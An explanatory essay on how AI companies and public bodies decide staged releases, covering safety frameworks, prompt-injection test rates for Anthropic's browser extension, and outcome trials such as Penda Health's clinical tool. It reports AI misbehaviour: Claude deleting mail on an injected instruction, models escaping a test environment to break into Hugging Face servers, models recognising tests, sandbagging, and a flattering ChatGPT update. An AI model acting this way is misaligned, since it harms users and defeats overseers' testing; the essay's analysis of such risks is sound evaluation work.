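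Suppose a company worries that its chatbot could help an amateur make poison. Chemists write 200 questions about the steps amateurs usually get wrong, and the company decides that a model answering more than 80 correctly is dangerous. The model answers 120 correctly. The company then trains it to refuse such questions, adds a filter, and pays experts to get past both. It has decided to release the chatbot only if at most 2 in 1,000 of their attempts succeed. Neither test depends on what users think of the chatbot.

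The company tests for ability here because a malicious user will keep trying until the model gives its best answer. If the company worried instead that an agent might delete files without permission, it would test how often the agent does so in ordinary work.

### What the companies' frameworks count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

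Each ability has two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a beginner meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to create a dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best tools available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or an appointee decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

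In this process, users' experience matters only as evidence of misuse or misbehaviour, so uptake, satisfaction and retention don't count. OpenAI can treat a gradual release to wider groups as a safeguard, provided it monitors them carefully for abuse. User reports that a model lied or ignored instructions count against it. Large-scale use can count in a model's favour only if it shows that the model consistently did what people asked without causing harm, which the number of users can't show.

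Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, but it has a broader stated aim of making sure that the benefits of Anthropic's models exceed their costs for the world at large. Uptake could be some evidence of benefits, so it could have a role here that it doesn't have in OpenAI's framework. That role would be small, because user satisfaction doesn't make a catastrophe less likely.

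Google has red lines for dangerous abilities too. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company recently added lower tiers, which it tracks before a model reaches the red lines for weapons of mass destruction and for misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions). On 30 September 2026 Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A Slovenian news report, *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, says Google planned to let the US government use the model first and to collect testers' feedback before a wider release. That feedback could be reports of dangerous behaviour or praise, and only the reports would help show whether the next stage is safe.

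### When a model reached the Critical threshold

OpenAI's thresholds have delayed models. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Before it was sure, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also says that its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and it prepared stronger safeguards for the release (*Path to Astra*).

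Here the uncertainty counted against the model. That puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, as Brundage wanted in 2025.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI hadn't specified them. A critic had pointed this out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was therefore still defining its security requirements in the weeks after it decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. Some of Astra's training continued under the new requirements while other work stayed paused.

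The tests themselves can cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff to the public.

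### Anthropic's browser extension

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. Its main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude deleted a user's messages without asking because an email claimed this was necessary for "mailbox hygiene".

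User signals would mostly fail to reveal harm from prompt injection. Users will complain if their emails disappear, but they may keep rating the extension highly if Claude has forwarded their emails to a thief without their knowledge.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a pilot in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive individual plan. Anthropic asked for testers who didn't have sensitive or safety-critical systems. It had already run 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, in which 23.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% succeeded with them. On four kinds of attack that only work in browsers, such as form fields invisible to humans, safeguards cut the rate from 35.7% to zero. The tests used a mode in which Claude takes most actions without asking permission, so users who approved each step had more protection.

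Before widening access, Anthropic wanted to consider more kinds of attack and get the rates "much closer to zero", but it did not say how close. The blogger Willison (2025) thought 11.2% was still a catastrophic failure rate, and doubted that it could be wise to release such a tool without completely reliable protection.

Access widened three times.

| Date | Who could use it | Attacks that succeeded with the latest safeguards | Anthropic's stated reason |
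|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% | To learn from real use |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Better resistance to attacks |
| December 2025 | All paid plans | No new figure in the announcement | "Months of real-world testing" |
| 2026 | General release on paid plans, with Claude allowed to act without approval | 0% to 0.3% on a harder test | Defences against prompt injection |

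In November, Anthropic said the safety improvements had "informed" its decision to expand, and that an attack success rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk. By December it was also advertising the feature users had requested most. Anthropic sensibly used demand to help decide what to build, while the test results remained its main published evidence of safety.

The percentages in the table aren't comparable, because Anthropic changed the test. In November it used an automated attacker that combined methods known to work and had 100 attempts at each task. The safeguards from August had halved the attack success rate on the original test, but against this attacker they cut the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

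By 2026, no attack in the test Anthropic had first developed for the pilot succeeded against its newest models, so Anthropic retired the test and had professional attackers supply stronger attacks. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Opus 4.5, running with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, failed against 16.7% of the new attacks that reached it, about 12 times the rate Anthropic had published when it widened access. Some of the difference may come from Anthropic's new scoring system and its decision to let the model reason before acting. Still, an attack success rate depends on the attacks as much as on the system, and a developer that keeps using an old test will see improvement even if real attackers are keeping up.

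The newest models did much better on the new attacks. With current safeguards, none succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found all involved low-severity situations.

A low attack success rate can still matter if the attacker is persistent. If each attempt has an independent 1.4% chance of working, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 76% chance of at least one success. At 0.3%, the chance is 26%.

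The number of victims also depends on the number of users. Suppose each user meets one attack a year. With 1,000 users and an 11.2% success rate, 112 people are victims. If the developer cuts the rate to 1.4% but expands to 100,000 users, there are 1,400 victims. Each user's risk is one-eighth of what it was, but more than 12 times as many people are harmed. To keep the number of victims at 112, the developer would have to cut the rate to about 0.1%. That is one reason to set a stricter threshold for each larger stage. Writing the threshold down before testing matters because a standard like "much closer to zero" lets the developer decide afterwards that any improvement was enough.

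### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what users might do with it, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The same ability that helps an attacker break into a system helps its owner find vulnerabilities, so giving defenders the model first allows them time to fix them.

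An outside review by the research organisation Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), partly supported Anthropic's judgement. It found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic now restricted what people could use the model for instead of who could use it.

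User ratings can count against a safeguard, as with Grok's image editor, and here the safeguard also affects innocent users. Suppose 2% of requests go to the weaker model, and nine in ten of those come from people with innocent purposes, such as a student doing computer security homework. They get worse answers and some press thumbs down, so the version without the safeguard would probably get better ratings in an A/B test.

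### GOV.UK Chat

The British government faced a similar choice over accuracy with GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using the government's website. In January 2024 the Government Digital Service reported that nearly 70% of people in its first pilot found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the answers fell short of the highest level of accuracy, which the service considered necessary for an official site, and in a few cases the chatbot presented invented information as fact.

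Some users underestimated the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A person who asks an official website whether they owe a tax has less reason to check the answer than someone who asks an ordinary chatbot, so user satisfaction is particularly weak evidence of accuracy here.

After the first pilot, the Government Digital Service kept working on the chatbot's accuracy and ran further tests rather than opening it to everyone. In November 2024, the government announced a trial with up to 15,000 business users, with added guardrails on which questions the chatbot should answer. The first pilot would have passed if the only requirement had been a majority of satisfied users.

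### Harms that nobody listed

A safety criterion covers only the harms that its designers thought of and chose to include. OpenAI tracks an ability under its framework only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions are reasonable for a list of potential catastrophes, but they exclude most of the harms that chatbots have been accused of causing. For example, growing lonelier over a year or slowly coming to believe in a conspiracy is a gradual harm, and it doesn't kill thousands of people at once.

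OpenAI published the framework on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began to roll out the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The framework probably would not have stopped that update, because it covers small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. The update had also passed the company's safety evaluations.

The same version of the framework removed persuasion from the list. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for users and by investigating misuse. The harm therefore still has some safeguards, but no longer a threshold that can block a release.

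A longer list would help, though each addition takes time and needs a working test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly because an advanced model's abilities depend on the tools and instructions people give it. It also reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

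### Models that recognise a test

Safety testing also depends on a system behaving the same way in the test as it will afterwards. The International AI Safety Report (2026), by more than 100 experts, warns that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests as tests and follows the rule in those. It will break the rule in only 1% of tests, so a developer with a limit of 2% would approve it. Running ten times as many tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. The developer has to make the tests harder to recognise or compare the results with records of real use.

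A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework calls for either finding a test that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate. That is safer than accepting the score, but it works only if someone notices the sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed, as well as tests by independent evaluators.

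User signals have one small advantage over safety tests, because people use the system for real tasks. But if a model behaves worse when it isn't being tested, users' ratings will reveal this only if the users can see what it did.

### How much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect test only measures the risk, and someone still has to decide whether that risk is low enough. Anthropic expanded access to its browser extension at an attack success rate it described as a meaningful risk, whereas Willison wanted complete protection. Another attack test wouldn't settle that disagreement, because they differ about how much harm the extension's benefits can justify.

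In older industries, regulators and engineers have had decades to agree on such limits. Ziosi and colleagues write that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models, and that scientists haven't reached a stable consensus on how to manage the newer risks. They find unsolved problems both in determining how much risk to accept and in deciding whether to deploy. Their review offers no solutions, and they warn that a stage with few listed problems may just have been studied less.

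In practice, each company sets its own limit. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and its Safety Advisory Group judges what is sufficient. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. This has some logic, since withholding a dangerous ability protects few people if anyone can get it elsewhere. But it also lets the least careful company influence the standard for everyone.

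Companies also largely assess their own work. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 but noted that they still rely mostly on self-reporting. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

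In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it hopes to move towards safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks that other safety-critical industries use. A safety case would at least force a company to state why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

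### Safe systems that help nobody

A chatbot that refused every request would pass almost any safety test. A browser agent that never managed to open a page would pass too, since it would never encounter a malicious one. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by calculating attack success rates only from attacks that reached the model. If it counted every attack it had planted, an agent that failed to reach the malicious pages would look more secure than one that completed its task.

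A system can meet a safety criterion and still be useless, but its users can notice this and stop using it. That is a good reason to require a minimum level of use as well as an acceptable safety result.

The organisation receiving a model can keep it from being ready for the next stage, even if the model is useful and reasonably safe. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes a tool in a large public school system that estimates children's body measurements from photographs, so that schools can refer those who may need help. The team built an early version within two months, but getting approval and access to collect data in more schools took over six months more. The tool has since reached about a dozen schools.

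The other tool listens to children reading aloud and looks for signs of learning difficulties. Before allowing a broader release, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, protection against stigmatising labels and a formal route for referring children to help. Without a referral route, the tool could correctly identify a child and leave the teacher with no way to get that child help. Neither accuracy tests nor the number of teachers using the tool would reveal this problem.

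Legara and colleagues propose checking five things before each stage: whether the tool fits the institution's approvals and daily work, whether it has the necessary data, whether qualified people can oversee it, whether there is money to maintain it, and whether it is legal. Depending on the results, the tool may be held back, released only as a pilot, or released more widely. The questions are reasonable, but they come from only two projects, have no numerical thresholds, and have not been tested as a predictor of success.

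These checks still concern conditions that should lead to good results, not the results themselves. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that few methods of evaluating AI examine both the process of building a system and its outcomes. A school could therefore satisfy every reviewer's condition for the reading tool without knowing whether the children the tool flagged learned to read any better.

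## Measuring outcomes during a staged rollout

To learn whether a reading tool helps children read, a school system has to compare children whose schools have it with similar children whose schools don't. A staged rollout already provides the second group, because some schools won't get the tool until the last stage. The school system only has to test the children in both groups, starting before the first schools get the tool.

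### Comparing offices that have a tool with offices still waiting

Suppose a government agency gives 10 of its 30 offices an AI tool that checks benefit claims. Before the rollout, all the offices made errors in 10% of claims. Three months later, the offices with the tool make errors in 7% of claims, and the 20 offices still waiting for it make errors in 9%.

Errors fell by 3 points where staff had the tool, but they also fell by 1 point where staff didn't, perhaps because the agency had simplified a form. The tool's effect is the difference between the two changes:

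(10 − 7) − (10 − 9) = 2 percentage points

Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. Because it compares changes, the groups don't have to start at the same level. If errors in the waiting offices had fallen from 14% to 13%, the answer would be the same.

The method assumes that errors in the first offices would also have fallen by 1 point without the tool. That is false if managers chose offices that were already improving, or offices that had just had an unusually bad month and would have recovered anyway. The method also assumes that the tool does not affect the waiting offices, and that nothing else changed in the first offices when they got it.

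That last assumption often fails, because introducing a system usually means changing other things as well. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, evaluated a tool that suggests how urgently British family practices should see each patient. To prepare for it, practices replaced eight urgency labels, such as "24-hour", with three: urgent, soon and routine. Each old label corresponded to a new one, so the share of patients at each level should have stayed about the same, but it shifted significantly without any influence from the AI. In a comparison of the months before and after the project, the effect of the new labels would have looked like an effect of the AI. To avoid this, the practices still waiting for the AI would need the new labels too.

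### Drawing lots for the order

If the agency draws lots to decide which offices go first, managers can't favour some over others. A stepped-wedge trial randomises the whole rollout in this way, with groups switching to the new treatment at randomly chosen times until all of them have it (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015, *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*).

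The table shows what the agency would see if errors fell by 1 point everywhere in February and the tool cut them by another 2 points.

| Offices | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 7% (tool) | 7% (tool) | 7% (tool) |
| Group B | 10% | 9% | 7% (tool) | 7% (tool) |
| Group C | 10% | 9% | 9% | 7% (tool) |

In February and March, the agency can compare offices with and without the tool in the same month. It can also compare each group before and after the switch, but group A's fall of 3 points includes 1 point that had nothing to do with the tool. Most analyses combine both kinds of comparison and adjust for the date. By April every office has the tool, so the agency can't distinguish a harmful effect that takes three months to appear from something else that affected every office.

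Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) note in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that drawing lots for the rollout order rules out biased choices, but that with few groups researchers may still have to adjust for differences between them. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* adds that groups ideally shouldn't know when their turn will come, though in practice they may need time to prepare. Staff who expect the tool next week might put off their hardest claims until then.

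Making people wait for something useful needs a justification. Hargreaves and colleagues argue that researchers who delay a treatment only to study it must be unsure whether it works, and that a stepped-wedge trial is easiest to defend when the rollout has to happen in phases anyway. A developer who releases a system in stages because it might be unsafe meets both conditions.

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, ran a staggered randomized trial of an AI scribe from the same company as the one UC Davis piloted. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* reports that UW Health couldn't start everyone at once. The trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to get access in week 1, 7 or 13 (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*). UW Health randomized clinicians within each specialty, whereas UC Davis had compared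 primary care clinicians with colleagues in other specialties.

Burnout fell by 20%, time spent on notes fell by 21 minutes and work outside clinic hours fell by 30 minutes, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). When Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of records, the reduction in work outside clinic hours shrank to about 11 minutes, and the data were then consistent with no reduction. The reduction in time spent on notes held up under a similar check. The burnout result comes from surveys of clinicians who had volunteered to try the AI scribe and knew whether they had it.

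Researchers can also use difference-in-differences when clinicians choose whether to use the tool. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians, in which the 1,809 who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. That is fairly close to the UW Health result. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the Stanford study, uses a weaker method, comparing visits with and without the tool. If doctors switch the scribe off for confusing cases, it will seem to save time even if it doesn't.

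### What uptake adds to the calculation

The agency's 2-point figure is an average over everyone in the first offices, including staff who never opened the tool. If 80% of the staff used it and the tool made no difference to the other 20%, the users account for the whole effect:

2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 percentage points

Uptake is useful during a staged rollout because it shows how much of the effect depends on people using the tool, and therefore how to respond to a disappointing result.

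| Fall in errors across the offices | Staff who used the tool | Fall in errors among users | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 80% | 2.5 points | None |
| 0.5 points | 20% | 2.5 points | Too few people use it |
| 0.5 points | 80% | 0.6 points | The tool helps little |

In the second case, the agency should find out why people avoid the tool. In the third, it should improve the tool or drop it. Judged by uptake alone, the third case would look as successful as the first.

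Dividing the average effect by the uptake rate estimates the effect on the people who chose to use the tool, who may benefit more than others would. UW Health's clinicians typically used the scribe for about 71% of notes, so a saving of 21 minutes implies about 30 minutes for someone who used it every time. The true figure is probably lower, since clinicians presumably used it where it helped most.

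Low uptake can also hide harm. Suppose an agency gives its staff a tool that raises users' error rate by 2 percentage points, but only 10% of staff use it. The overall error rate rises by 0.2 points, which nobody would notice, so the agency might decide that the tool is harmless and make it compulsory. A developer therefore needs a minimum level of uptake before it can trust good safety results from a stage.

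### Support agents who got help at different times

The 15% average gain for customer-support agents mentioned earlier comes from a staggered rollout studied in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). The 5,172 agents answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company, and an AI tool suggested replies that they could use, edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times because the company had a limited budget and only two people to run the required training. On an average team, 5% of agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it by January 2021.

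The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison.

| Comparison | Chats resolved per hour | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the tool and agents who never got it | 2.5 and 1.7 | 47% |
| Agents who got the tool, after and before | 2.5 and 2.0 | 25% |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for each agent's experience | 0.3 more | 15% |

Comparing agents who had the tool with those who didn't is misleading because the agents who got it were already better. Comparing agents before and after they got it includes improvement that would have come with experience. Managers chose who went first instead of assigning the tool at random, so even the 15% estimate depends on the assumption that the other agents show what would have happened without the tool. To guard against managers favouring strong agents, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the effect from the date each agent's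 team started, and found a larger gain of 0.55 chats an hour.

Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more chats an hour. The most skilled agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly, yet they followed the AI's suggestions more closely over time. One reason for this rise in uptake may be that part of their pay depended on targets such as chats per hour. Customer satisfaction didn't change, so a company that judged the tool by it would have missed the gain in speed.

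### An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones, and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but don't have to act on it.

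*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Penda could therefore compare how often visits ended with a serious problem unresolved when clinicians could see the alerts and when they could not.

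At first the alerts made almost no difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Usage counts would not have shown this, because the tool ran automatically in every visit. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed an enthusiast at each clinic to coach colleagues, and showed clinicians how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

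A panel of 108 doctors looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it.

| Type of error | First month | After Penda's push to raise use |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Ordering tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
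| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer |

In the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Penda both coached users and improved the tool, so coaching may explain only part of the later gain.

Clinicians liked the tool throughout. In the first two weeks, about 87% of their ratings were already thumbs up, although the tool was barely reducing treatment errors. Of the 57 clinicians with the tool, 36 answered a survey, and all 36 said it improved their care.

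The error figures have weaknesses too. The panel judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. OpenAI also paid for the study and helped analyse it.

The effect on patients was unclear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. Chance could easily produce that gap, and about 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Visits also took longer with the tool, 16 minutes compared with 13.

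### The randomised trial that followed

A trial designed to measure patients' health began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that didn't clear up. Experts judged each case.

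Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The groups came from different mixes of clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The data are consistent with odds from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning that the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

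The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The formula for A/B tests gives a similar answer, with about 78,000 patients needed in each group to detect a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.8%.

As in the earlier study, experts gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool than to those of clinicians who didn't. Those ratings are a surrogate endpoint, and the trial was too small to show whether better ratings mean healthier patients. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, which is unsurprising since they never saw the tool.

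This time nobody pushed clinicians to use Penda's tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The weak result may therefore partly reflect how little clinicians acted on the advice. Without these figures on uptake, Penda couldn't tell whether to improve the tool or its training.

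### Guardrails and users held back

An online company may test hundreds of changes a year and can't run a medical-style trial for each. Instead, it can choose one measure to improve and several guardrail measures that must not get worse, such as crashes, complaints or wrong answers in a checked sample. A change that improves the main measure but worsens a guardrail measure isn't released.

A guardrail needs enough data to detect the harm. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong, and the company wants to block any update that raises this to 11%. By the usual formula, the company has to check about 14,400 answers from each version. If it checks only 500 from each, it will usually find no clear rise even if there is one, and the update will pass.

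*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% because people had to search again to find what they wanted, and advertising revenue per person rose by more than 30% because the adverts looked better beside bad results. Both were important measures for Bing, so the bug appeared to be a large improvement. The researchers recommended tracking how often people come back to search, reasoning that satisfied people return more often but need fewer searches each time. This measure also relies on user behaviour, but it is sensible for a search engine because users can often tell whether they found what they were looking for.

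The company that makes UW Health's AI scribe can change the software without notice, so every two weeks UW Health checks guardrail measures of note-writing and use that are not among the trial's main outcomes. It uses difference-in-differences to look for sudden shifts and investigates any it finds.

Once everyone has the new version, a company has no comparison group, so slow effects are hard to detect. It can keep one by holding back the update from a small group, say 1% of users, for a year. Suppose an update raises messages per person by 3% in its first fortnight, but after six months people who have it send 2% fewer than the held-back group. Without that group, the company would see only a decline and might attribute it to the summer holidays. The company can also compare signs of distress in the two groups. It should still give urgent safety fixes to the held-back users.

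Holding people back gets harder as a product becomes popular, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI.

### Recording use beside its costs

Most organisations that buy AI systems can't run such experiments. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes that a shared body do some of the work. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to have large panels of people do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. It would log whether they used the AI, how often they overrode it, and whether they returned to their old way of working.

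FRAME would publish its findings in six groups of indicators. One covers how many people use a system and how often. Another covers what happens when they use it, including errors, rework, over-reliance and the effort of checking the output. The others cover differences between groups of users, early signs of harm, value to the organisation and longer-term effects on society.

Recording uptake, rework and over-reliance together would distinguish between tools that have the same uptake. Suppose 80% of panellists use each of two report-writing tools, but they redo 5% of the text from one and 40% of the text from the other. The first tool's low rework figure would be a bad sign if panellists were passing on most of its mistakes unnoticed, so the over-reliance figure matters too. Schwartz and Waters treat adoption and retention only as evidence of whether people can use an interface as its designers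 intended.

FRAME is still a plan. Its panellists would work on set scenarios, with safe substitutes for dangerous tasks, so it would complement, not replace, measurements from a real rollout. FRAME also sets no threshold for how much rework or over-reliance should stop a release.

### Where outcome measures fail

Outcome results can arrive too late to inform a rollout decision. A child's reading may take a year to improve, and Agweyu and colleagues thought that even 14 days may have been too short to capture all the benefits of fewer errors. A developer that updates its model every few weeks will rarely wait for results, and will probably use a proxy that hasn't been checked against outcomes.

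People can also disagree about which outcome to measure. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which AI improved how customer-service agents dealt with customers but not how often they solved the underlying problem. A company that measured only the quality of the conversations would keep the tool, though it might drop it if it measured solved problems. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still an open question which main outcome to use for a general-purpose tool in primary care, because a measure specific to one disease misses most of what the tool does, and deaths and hospital stays are rare.

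Some apparent outcome measures are closer to measures of satisfaction. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of Penda's patients sought care elsewhere after receiving only appropriate medicines, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted antibiotics and looked elsewhere when the clinician rightly refused. If Penda had judged its clinicians by how many patients went elsewhere, it would have favoured worse prescribing.

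Spillover between groups distorts the comparison. If staff in the agency's waiting offices pick up tips from colleagues who have the tool, and their errors fall by an extra half point, the measured effect drops from 2 points to 1.5. One Penda clinician reported "a ripple effect on non users of AI", whose notes had also improved. Assigning whole clinics instead of individual clinicians would reduce spillover, but the trial would need many more clinics.

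Spillover can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants for the same jobs have an AI tool that writes their applications. They may get more interviews than the other 90, but only by taking interviews from them. Comparing the two groups would show a large gain, but if all 100 had the tool, nobody would be better off.

The system may change during the study. Penda revised its tool throughout the first month, and Agweyu and colleagues call their result a benchmark for its time, because newer models will probably do better. If a developer replaces the model halfway through a rollout, the early groups' results describe a version that nobody uses any more. The developer can keep the version fixed until the stage ends, which delays improvements, or compare each new version with the previous one, which shows whether the system is getting better but not whether people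 would be better off without it.
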